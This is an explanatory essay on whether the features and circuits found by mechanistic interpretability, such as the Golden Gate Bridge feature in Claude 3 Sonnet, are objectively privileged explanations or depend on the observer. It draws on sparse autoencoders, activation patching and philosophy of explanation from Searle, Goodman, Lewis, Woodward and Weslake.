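# Whether the abstractions found in neural networks are explanatorily privileged or observer-relative

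## What interpretability researchers say they find inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. People design the training procedure, but they don't specify what the network learns, which is stored as an enormous collection of numbers. Researchers examine those numbers, along with the intermediate values produced when the network runs, and describe them in terms of features, circuits and learned algorithms. Each description is an abstraction because it leaves out some of the system's detail. People disagree about whether these abstractions explain a network's behaviour better than rival descriptions regardless of who is asking, or are favoured because of the limits and interests of the people using them.

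In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic reported millions of recurring patterns in the internal activity of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The texts that activated one of these patterns most strongly nearly all referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although the researchers had extracted the pattern from text alone. When they increased its strength, the model's answers began to centre on the bridge, as Anthropic described in *Golden Gate Claude*. The researchers therefore named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

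The name "Golden Gate Bridge" does not fit the feature perfectly. The feature also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes posted online, objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature is active. A better label might fix that. It is harder to determine whether the feature is a part of the network, as a piston is part of an engine, or a division that people find convenient.

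### Activations, layers and weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of arithmetic steps called layers. The weights are the numbers that govern each step. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a given input, so they change with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. If the layer has d neurons, the list is a vector, or a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space.

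Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, which the layers update in turn. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token's position to another's. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues took the vectors they studied from the residual stream halfway through the model.

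### From neurons to directions

The simplest candidate for a meaningful part is the single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to its own orientation. They gave seven arguments for calling these neurons curve detectors. Images they optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited the neurons most. The neurons also responded to synthetic curves at the expected angles, but not to straight lines. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started.

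The other three arguments were based on the connections between neurons. The weights leading into the neurons can be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and the later units that take input from them respond to things like circles and spirals. When the researchers set weights by hand to detect curves, they reproduced much of the original behaviour. They conceded that some rare second stimulus might also excite the neurons.

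Other neurons are harder to interpret this way. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could not find a subtle property that all three share. They called such neurons polysemantic and proposed that they result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons to fit in more features than it has neurons. In Barez and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, a layer with d dimensions encodes m features, where m is much larger than d.

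According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. If the direction is a fixed vector φ, then the projection φ·h measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the activations h, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Versions of the hypothesis differ in whether they cover all concepts (the strong version) or only some (the weak version).

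A toy example shows how directions make superposition possible. A layer with two neurons can represent three features using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, their projections are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only if features are seldom active together. Neither neuron responds to just one feature. The second neuron's activation, for instance, rises with the second feature and falls with the third. Real models have far more dimensions, which leaves room for a great many almost perpendicular directions that interfere much less.

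Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since such neurons can also arise when a network has no more features than neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy case the three directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them beforehand, and the usual tool for finding candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used the following form. For an activation vector x, the first half of the SAE computes a strength for each dictionary entry i:

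fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries can be exactly off. The second half rebuilds the activations from the entries that are on, with dᵢ as the direction that belongs to entry i and b as a learned constant vector:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which pushes the SAE to represent each vector with few active entries, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The formula has no term for meaning or for what the language model later does with the activations.

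The experimenters choose λ and the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues set λ at 5 and trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of the entries were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

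The Golden Gate Bridge feature is in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The 1-million-feature dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. SAEs trained on the same layer can therefore divide things up differently.

Training gives each feature in the dictionary a number and a direction, but no name. Researchers read the texts that activate the feature most, propose a description and test it. Templeton and colleagues set two conditions: the described concept should reliably be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature's strength should produce relevant changes in behaviour. To test the first, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating examples per feature against the proposed description. Examples with high activations scored very well. But the researchers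 had picked these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and warned against taking them as typical of the dictionary.

### Circuits and interventions

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network gets from input to output, which a list of features alone does not explain. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that researchers say produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are features or larger components, and its edges are the connections along which information flows.

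The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Suppose the text is A B C A B and the model must predict the next token. In the first layer, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention step) writes some information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C now carries information about B. In the second layer, another head, working at the second B, uses this information to pick out the position of C, which is the correct next token. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same.

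To check such a story, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In ablation they remove a component's contribution, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average. In activation patching they substitute the values that the component takes on some other input, often an altered version of the original. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of components S on an input x as

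s(x) = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

where M is some score computed from the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. If disabling a circuit damages the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it; if the circuit preserves the behaviour when everything outside it carries values from a corrupted run, it is sufficient. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. The survey's estimate is that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

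An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a claim about an algorithm. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the sum in a certain place, and then adding the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the contents of that place from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now return 12, because the stored sum has changed from 3 to 9. Unlike ablation, which could show only that the place matters, the interchange also tests what it holds.

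### Two things called "feature"

This report has so far used "feature" in two senses, as the literature does. The philosopher Iwan Williams points out this ambiguity in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. Olah and colleagues describe networks as consisting of "meaningful, understandable features", which are inside the network. Elsewhere in the same essay, they write of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are features of the dog.

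Williams's remedy is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content, a distinction taken from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in activation space. The content is what that state represents, such as a curve, a dog's head or a bridge. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content.

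For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its content might be the bridge, or something broader, such as famous landmarks in general but this bridge most of all. A researcher could be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content, by dividing the activations correctly but misnaming the pieces, or could give a sensible name to a piece that isn't a real unit.

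A reader who replied to Williams thought a different ambiguity was harder to keep track of. Some things are called features because of their statistical properties at one place in the network, as SAE entries are, and others because of their effect on the whole computation. A search for the first kind won't necessarily find the same items as a search for the second.

### From founding claims to working definitions

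Olah and colleagues set out the programme in 2020 as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The researchers called all three claims speculative and modelled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They intended their claims both as statements about the nature of networks and as advice on useful ways to understand them. Much of the later argument is about whether the claims can hold in one sense but not the other.

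Six years later, the definitions are more guarded. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, which need not have a natural human description. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. The structure need not be a straight line, because there is good evidence that some representations are not linear. Finding one such structure for a concept does not show that it is the only one. For example, a direction that steers a model towards refusing requests may be one of several structures involved in refusal. They also say that a circuit "can serve as a description" of a mechanism, which is a weaker claim than saying that the circuit is the mechanism.

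The survey's definition of concepts allows for ones that humans have no words for, yet the same chapter reserves the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which is not quite consistent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Position*, a paper on the causal claims that interpretability researchers make. They define a feature as "simply a subspace" of a space of representations (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region). Further evidence is then needed to show whether the subspace means anything.

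Interpretability researchers are also strict about what the usual evidence supports. A trained SAE gives a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well, but this doesn't show that the set is unique. A good label predicts when a direction will be active but doesn't establish its causal role. Ablating a circuit shows that this ablation changed behaviour on the prompts tested, though another circuit might have passed the same test.

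### The search for the true parts

Some researchers use bolder language than these cautious definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from two prominent overviews of the field. Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe much of the field's work as a search for "the true, disentangled features" and for "ground truth network features". Sharkey and colleagues (2025) write of "carving neural networks at their joints", an image that goes back to Plato. Such phrases suggest that a network has one correct division into parts, which was there before anyone looked. Another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), similarly contrasts "true causal mechanisms" with artifacts of "human-imposed narratives".

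The wording affects how researchers read their results. When a larger SAE splits one feature into several finer ones, researchers often treat the split as a fault in the method. Williams and colleagues observe that it is a fault only if there was a right number of features to find. They also grant that interpretability researchers sometimes accept different decompositions for different uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "mechanistic realism" for the position that a network implements one particular algorithm, and adds that a realist who hopes to recover that algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or expect "a unique mechanistic description". For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the question is whether an investigator studying the same model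 with other tools, other interests or far greater computational power would have any reason to single out the feature's direction.

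## What "explanatorily privileged" and "observer-relative" mean

Someone who calls the Golden Gate Bridge feature a privileged way of describing Claude 3 Sonnet could mean at least four things. They could mean that the pattern is in the model's activity whether or not anyone looks for it (existence), that no rival division of the activations is correct (uniqueness), or that the feature explains some behaviour better than rival descriptions do (superiority). The most demanding claim, independence, adds to superiority that the feature would still explain the behaviour better for a mind quite unlike a human one.

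An abstraction can have each of these without the next. One animal can be an echidna, a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate at once, an example Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, take from the philosophy of language. All four classifications describe something real about the animal, so existence doesn't imply uniqueness. Scholz and Vosgerau add that most realists today accept more than one way of organising the natural world.

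Uniqueness doesn't guarantee superiority either. The number 60 has exactly one prime factorisation, 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, but 5 × 12 is more useful for explaining why sixty pupils exactly filled five buses with twelve seats each. Similarly, an SAE's training objective might have a single best solution for some layer, and that solution might still explain nothing about the model's answers, which the objective doesn't measure.

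An explanation can be superior without being independent of the observer. An engineer might see from a graph why a machine shakes at one particular speed, but get nothing from a table of the same ten thousand readings. The graph explains better only to someone who takes in shapes more easily than columns of figures, so it would have no advantage for a program that reads both equally well.

An abstraction is explanatorily privileged if it has both superiority and independence for a given explanandum (the fact or behaviour to be explained). It needn't be the only correct one, since another abstraction could be best for another explanandum. Independence is hard to test because different minds can share the same limits. A Martian with a human-sized memory, for example, might favour the same abstractions as people do because of that memory limit. Agreement between minds is therefore good evidence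 of independence only when they differ in the limits that could explain the agreement.

### Five things a description can depend on

"Relative" is as ambiguous as "privileged", because a description of a network can depend on at least five things. Only the last row of the table is about an outside observer.

| What the description depends on | Everyday example | Example in a network |
|---|---|---|
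| The question asked | Worn tyres explain why a car skidded, but not why it was on that road | The bridge feature might explain why an answer mentions San Francisco, but not why it is in English |
| The range of inputs and interventions | A spring stretches in proportion to its load, until the load is too great | A circuit may account for a behaviour on the test prompts and fail on others |
| The method and its settings | A coastline comes out longer when the ruler is shorter | A larger SAE may have a feature for one bridge where a smaller one has a feature for tourist attractions |
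| A reader inside the network | The notches of a key matter only in relation to a lock | A direction matters to a later layer only if that layer's weights respond to it |
| An outside observer's capacities or interests | A graph shows people a trend that they would miss in a table | A label may suit people because they already have a word for the concept |

One way to tell them apart is to change the observer while keeping the question, inputs, method and network fixed. If two researchers with different interests run the same SAE code on the same activations, with the same settings and random starting values, they should get the same dictionary. But a label that one finds natural may mean nothing to the other.

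The fact that people choose the questions and the settings doesn't make everything in the table observer-relative, because choosing a question doesn't decide its answer. Human interests determine whether anyone compares the heights of two mountains, and in which units, but not which mountain is higher. The case for observer-relativity is stronger for methods. Suppose nothing about the network or the question favours a larger dictionary over a smaller one. If a researcher still prefers the larger one, the preference must come from her own tastes or needs, so a result that seemed to depend only on a setting in fact depends on her.

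### Searle's screwdriver

The philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, explains "observer-relative" with a screwdriver. Its mass and chemical composition are what he calls intrinsic features, because it has them whatever anyone thinks of it. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative, because the object is one only if people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. As a rough test, Searle asks whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. The moon would still cause the tides, so that feature is intrinsic, but its being beautiful tonight is observer-relative.

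Observer-relative facts need not be matters of opinion. Searle distinguishes two senses of "subjective". A judgement is epistemically subjective if its truth depends on people's attitudes and points of view, like the judgement that Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens. A thing is ontologically subjective if its existence depends on a mind, as a pain does. Being a screwdriver is ontologically subjective because it depends on people's attitudes, but we can still establish as a fact whether a given object is a screwdriver.

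Searle holds that functions and computation are always observer-relative. It is intrinsic to nature that the heart pumps blood, but calling this its function adds the value people place on survival. If people valued thumping noises above everything else, he says, the heart's function would be to thump. On this account, calling certain neurons in InceptionV1 "curve detectors" combines a causal fact, that they respond to curves, with a function that people assign to them, detecting curves.

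Some philosophers define functions causally to avoid this conclusion. On Larry Wright's definition, which Searle discusses, Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. If training shaped a neuron as it did because responding to curves reduced the network's errors, the neuron would have that function without an observer assigning it. Searle objects that colds would then have the function of spreading cold germs, and that the definition doesn't explain why some hearts count as better than others. A circuit explanation needs only the causal facts about what the neuron responds to and what it affects, so it doesn't depend on who is right about the word "function".

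### Money, constellations, centres of mass and temperature

Searle's test is about what exists, but the dispute over interpretability is mostly about which descriptions explain. Money is observer-relative on Searle's account, because paper is money only if people treat it as money. Yet the chemistry of paper and ink doesn't explain why a waiter in a Paris café brings a beer and accepts a few printed slips in return. Even a Martian studying the café would have to mention that the people there treat the slips as money. The description in terms of money is therefore the better explanation for anyone, even though it depends on minds. Those minds are part of the system under study, which makes them more like later layers that use a network's activations than like a researcher studying the network from outside.

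A constellation is much less explanatorily privileged. The angles between the stars of Orion depend on viewing them from Earth, but not on a mind, since a camera here would record the same angles with nobody present. But some of those stars are hundreds of light years farther away than others, and grouping them explains nothing about how any of them behaves. People grouped them because they are bright and make a figure that human eyes pick out. The Pleiades also look like a group to the naked eye, but they formed together from the same cloud of gas, which explains why they are about the same age and move together.

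A centre of mass is not a part of anything. For a body made of masses m₁, m₂ and so on at positions r₁, r₂ and so on, it is the point

R = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

The centre of mass, R, of a ring lies in its empty middle. The centre of mass also explains the flight of a thrown hammer. The forces between the hammer's parts cancel in pairs, so the total outside force equals the total mass times the acceleration of R. If air resistance is negligible, R follows a smooth parabola while the head and handle tumble around it. This derivation doesn't depend on human limitations. But the centre of mass doesn't help explain why the handle snapped on landing. An abstraction can therefore be privileged for explaining one thing and useless for explaining another. It also need not correspond to any single component, which is relevant to features that a network spreads over many neurons.

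Temperature is similar, but it applies only under some conditions. The temperatures of two bodies in contact determine which way heat flows between them, whoever is measuring, but a gas in the middle of an explosion may have no single temperature. The feeling of warmth is observer-relative. On a cool day, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of the hand faster.

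### Grue and natural properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in 1955 to show that evidence alone does not single out the right categories. In the definition that Scholz and Vosgerau quote, "grue" applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Before t, every emerald examined and found green is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, even though the first implies that emeralds not examined before t are blue.

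Labels for features have the same problem. The labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the Golden Gate Bridge in texts written before 2030, and the Eiffel Tower in later ones" apply to the same texts in a researcher's current test set.

Goodman answered the obvious objection, that grue is more complicated than green, by arguing that this depends on the starting vocabulary. He defined "bleen" to apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, green is the more complicated term, defined as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

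In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) argues that some properties are objectively privileged. He counts any class of things as a property, including arbitrary ones such as the class of grue things, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Properties in this abundant sense carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well". He therefore picks out a small minority as natural. Sharing these properties makes things resemble one another, and they are relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees, so being metallic can be fairly natural without being fundamental.

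Every direction in a network's activation space, including those nobody would bother to name, exists in the same sense that every class is a property. Claiming that a feature exists is therefore interesting only if something distinguishes its direction from the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* draws from Lewis's remarks the proposal that one property is more natural than another if it has a simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties. According to the entry, it is entirely open whether this proposal works. Even if it does, it wouldn't obviously count SAE features as especially natural. Suppose we treat the activations of single neurons as the perfectly natural properties. Defining a direction then takes one coefficient per neuron, so the Golden Gate Bridge direction needs about as many as a randomly chosen direction,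 while a single neuron needs only one. A defender of the feature would have to start from something other than neurons, such as what the model's later layers respond to.

Lewis rejected a "psychologistic theory of naturalness", on which properties are natural because human thought happens to feature them. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is needed. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham try to modify Lewis's accounts of counterfactuals, reference and other matters so that they don't require perfectly natural properties.

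Scholz and Vosgerau side with Lewis against the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who represents concepts as regions in a geometric space built from data such as people's judgements of similarity. Gärdenfors holds that a natural concept must be a convex region, so anything between two members is also a member. Green meets this condition, but grue splits into two separate regions once time is one of the dimensions. Scholz and Vosgerau object that convexity describes how minds economise and isn't by itself connected to how the world divides. If they are right, finding convex regions inside a network wouldn't show that the world divides the same way. But an interpretability researcher is trying to explain the network, and how the network sorts its inputs is a fact about the network that doesn't depend on who is studying it.

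### Ontic and epistemic explanation

So far "explains better" has gone undefined, and philosophers disagree about what an explanation is. On the ontic conception, explanations are facts in the world. Wesley Salmon traced this view to José Alberto Coffa, for whom "what explains an event is whatever produced it" (quoted in Michał Oleksowicz). If a short circuit caused a fire, then the short circuit explains the fire even if no one ever investigates. Sentences about the cause only report the explanation. Carl Craver defends a version of the view in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014).

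On the epistemic conception, explaining is something people do with representations. Craver describes a large family of such views, including William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's, on which scientists explain a phenomenon by bringing it under a general representation, model or schema. Alisa Bokulich goes further in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), arguing that even the thing explained is, in the first instance, a particular representation of the phenomenon, set within a research programme.

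The ontic view is a poor match for privilege, and so is the epistemic view for observer-relativity. Carl Hempel, whom Craver places in the representational family, took many explanations to be deductions from general laws, and a deduction's validity doesn't depend on who reads it. On the ontic side, when a short circuit starts a fire, the oxygen in the room and the position of every molecule in the wire also help to produce it. The causal facts alone don't determine that the short circuit is the cause worth mentioning.

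Some of the dispute may come from different uses of the word "explanation". Craver separates four: explanation as a communicative act, as a text or other representation, as a cognitive act and as an objective structure. Eric Hochstein, in *Dimensions of explanation*, replies that these are not separate concepts, because every scientific explanation has communicative, representational and ontic dimensions. On his account, a feature-based explanation could be sound about the network but poorly communicated, or the other way round.

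### Can a definition settle the matter?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a side through their definition of the field. They define it as the search for explanations that are model-level (about the network itself, not the software around it), ontic (referring only to real entities), causal-mechanistic (giving the steps from cause to effect without gaps) and falsifiable. For example, the explanation that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off a desk, is causal-mechanistic but not ontic, because there is no aether.

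The aether example also shows the limits of the definition. If features turned out to be like the aether, explanations that mention them would not count as mechanistic interpretability, even if they had been published under that name. The definition requires the entities in an explanation to be real, but it does not show that features are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no clear test for whether a feature is a real entity, so they also offer an argument.

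The argument starts from the Explanatory View, which holds that a network that generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. The ideal version of this explanation, the "ur-explanation", accounts for the model's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of its learned internal structures. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's actual activations, so an explanation can predict the right outputs and still be unfaithful.

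They argue that there is an ur-explanation to find by adapting the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous. It holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They apply it first to networks, which predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations under intervention, then it is probably close to the ur-explanation.

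This gives some support to the claim that an ur-explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that it is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this, because none of its premises rules out a rival that predicts equally well. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are (3, 1). We can explain them as a combination of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 1, or of (1, 1) and (1, −1) with strengths 2 and 1. Both give exactly (3, 1), so we can't choose between them by how well they match the activations.

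Their measure of faithfulness doesn't favour abstractions over raw detail either, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such records are typically not good explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. Concision might be a fact about the description, but whether something is illuminating depends at least partly on the reader.

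Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this dependence, calling the best explanation "interpreter-relative" in two senses. It is value-laden, because someone who wants to steer a model can use a rougher explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety. It is theory-laden, because it depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and sense of what is easy to understand. These two senses conflate several of the dependences in the table. The precision that a safety guarantee requires is part of the question, and once it is fixed, whether an explanation is precise enough does not depend on the interpreter. Their main example of theory-ladenness is the SAE, whose user must assume that features are sparse and linear. This is dependence on a method, since an alien using the same SAE would make the same assumptions. Dependence on what people find easy to understand is observer-relativity in the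 strict sense, and they address it only with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans will be able to understand what matters in a network's behaviour.

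## Whether a mind without limits would still need high-level explanations

The main argument that features and circuits are observer-relative turns on an imaginary reasoner with unlimited memory and speed, much like the Martians whom the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined predicting people's behaviour from physics alone. It has four premises:

1. A network's weights and its input fix its output.
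2. A reasoner without limits who knew the weights and the input could work out the output. The same reasoner could work out what the output would have been if any weight, input or activation had been different.
3. A feature or circuit would therefore give this reasoner only economy, meaning a shorter description and less calculation.
4. Economy matters only to minds with limits.

If all four are true, abstractions are better explanations only for limited minds, so no abstraction has the independence that explanatory privilege requires. The argument is compatible with the Golden Gate Bridge feature existing and with people being right to use it.

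Philosophers of science have long had the same dispute about physics and the other sciences. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, calls the two sides fundamentalism and autonomy. Fundamentalism holds that biology, economics and other higher-level sciences cannot explain more deeply than fundamental physics in any respect. Autonomy holds that they can in at least one respect, in some contexts. Fundamentalists needn't want biologists to switch to physics, since nobody can in practice do biology with equations for particles. For neural networks, the weights and activations correspond to physics, and features and circuits correspond to biology.

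### What the weights settle

The first premise is close to trivial for a program that does exact arithmetic. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but if the random draws count as part of the input, two runs can't differ in their output, or in which circuit was active, unless they also differ in some weight, input or activation. In philosophical terms, the higher-level facts supervene on the lower-level ones.

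Some questions about a network depend partly on facts outside it. The weights alone aren't enough to explain why training produced them, or to tell whether an answer about the bridge is true. But a defender of the argument can give the reasoner the facts about the training run and San Francisco as well.

The second premise is more ambitious because it covers what would have happened as well as what did. This matters on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which we explain an outcome by showing how it would have changed if someone had intervened on its causes. An intervention on a variable is a change that can affect the outcome only through that variable. An explanation is better the more questions it lets us answer about what would have happened if things had been different. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023)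 adopts this measure but acknowledges that other accounts of explanatory power may give different results.

Woodward once argued that high-level explanations answer some of these questions that low-level ones don't. His example is a gas in a cylinder. Suppose one mole of gas at 300 kelvin fills 25 litres, at a pressure of about 100 kilopascals. Someone pulls out the piston until the volume doubles, while a heater keeps the temperature constant, and the pressure falls to about 50 kilopascals. One explanation follows the collisions of some 6 × 10²³ molecules from their exact starting positions. The other uses the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which also gives the pressure for any other volume or temperature. Woodward claimed that the molecular explanation lacks this information.

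Weslake replies that nothing is missing. The laws of collision in the molecular explanation also determine what would have happened from any other starting positions, and physicists justify the gas law by applying those same laws to a range of starting positions. Similarly, a network's weights determine what it would have done with another prompt, although a record of its activations on one prompt does not. So the second premise holds, provided the reasoner has the weights.

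Woodward has since put more emphasis on the difference between an explanation that is implicit in a theory and one that somebody has produced. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman remarked that he didn't understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Physicists could explain it only after Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer worked out what it depends on. This is a good reason for working scientists to value high-level theories, but it doesn't refute the second premise, which is about a reasoner who can carry out every derivation. Woodward distrusts intuitions about such a reasoner. He says he has no strong intuition about whether economics would explain financial markets better than particle physics would if someone could do the physics.

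### Pegs, rabbits and pigeons

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Philosophers who reject it usually start from examples in which the extra detail seems to make an explanation worse.

Hilary Putnam's example is a square peg that won't go into a round hole. If the peg's sides are 10 millimetres long, its diagonal is about 14.1 millimetres, so it can't enter a hole 12 millimetres across as long as the peg and board are rigid. The positions of all the atoms in the peg and board would imply the same result. But nearly all of those positions could have been slightly different and the peg still wouldn't have fitted.

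*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) discusses a version of Alan Garfinkel's example in which an area has few rabbits because the number of foxes rose the season before. An ecologist who listed where each fox went each night would give a more detailed cause, but the foxes could have taken many other routes and left just as few rabbits.

In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "because the target was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target. Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

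Jerry Fodor argued that the higher-level sciences are autonomous and that their kinds are real in addition to the physical ones. His argument rests on multiple realisability, the fact that very different physical arrangements can amount to the same higher-level thing. A payment can consist of coins on a counter or a changed number in a bank's computer. Similarly, two transformers with different weights can both contain an induction circuit.

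Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, reports Barry Loewer's criticism that Fodor wavers between two readings of "autonomous". On the first, ecologists can do their work without learning quantum mechanics, but this might be true only because the quantum calculations are too hard for them. On the second, the ecological facts could have been different while all the physical facts stayed the same, which contradicts Fodor's own view that ecological facts supervene on physical facts.

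Multiple realisability is also too weak to defeat the third premise. It requires only that some different low-level arrangements produce the same high-level result. Two networks with different weights might both contain an induction circuit, even though other differences in their weights strongly affect how often each predicts the next token correctly.

### Is a more general explanation a deeper one?

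Weslake defends the autonomy of high-level explanations by separating two kinds of generality. The laws of molecular motion are more general than the gas law, which holds only under certain conditions. But an explanation combines laws with a description of the particular case, and the gas-law explanation is more general than the molecular one. The molecular explanation of a gas's pressure includes the exact starting position of every molecule, so it applies to only one type of system, while the gas-law explanation also applies to many others with the same temperature and volume. Weslake calls the range of systems an explanation covers its degree of abstraction, and he counts this as one dimension of explanatory depth, to be weighed against others.

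One difficulty is that anyone can make an explanation more general by adding "or". For example, the disjunction of Newton's laws and the gas law covers both planets and gases, but it doesn't explain either of them more deeply. Weslake answers that half of the disjunction is redundant whenever someone uses it to explain something. But a mind without limits could also write out an infinitely long list of all the molecular arrangements that would have produced the observed pressure. This list is harder to deal with, because nothing on it is redundant in the same way and it seems to cover exactly the cases that the gas-law explanation covers.

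Weslake answers that the gas law would also hold in a world with different fundamental physics. The law holds whether the molecules obey Newtonian or quantum mechanics, so the gas-law explanation covers physically impossible systems that are missing from the list. He concedes that some high-level explanations may lack this feature. Those explanations are no deeper than the corresponding lists, and the preference for them must have another basis.

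Woodward finds this unconvincing. There is presumably also a possible world in which little men push the molecules around just as the gas law requires, and it's hard to see how that makes the law a better explanation of real gases. He thinks the comparison with Newtonian gases is useful instead because real gases share certain general features with them, and those features are enough to produce the gas law. Given those features, the more specific details of quantum mechanics make no further difference to the law.

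Woodward's version applies better to neural networks. If someone wants to know why Claude 3 Sonnet repeated a phrase, it helps to learn which of the model's internal details could have been different without changing the result. Learning that a circuit diagram would also fit some other model adds little.

### The variables problem

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionists can't turn Yablo's idea of proportionality into a rule for choosing the right level of detail, because their account places almost no limits on what counts as a variable. Anything that can take at least two values qualifies. For each possible rule, she constructs a variable that satisfies the rule but that no scientist would use.

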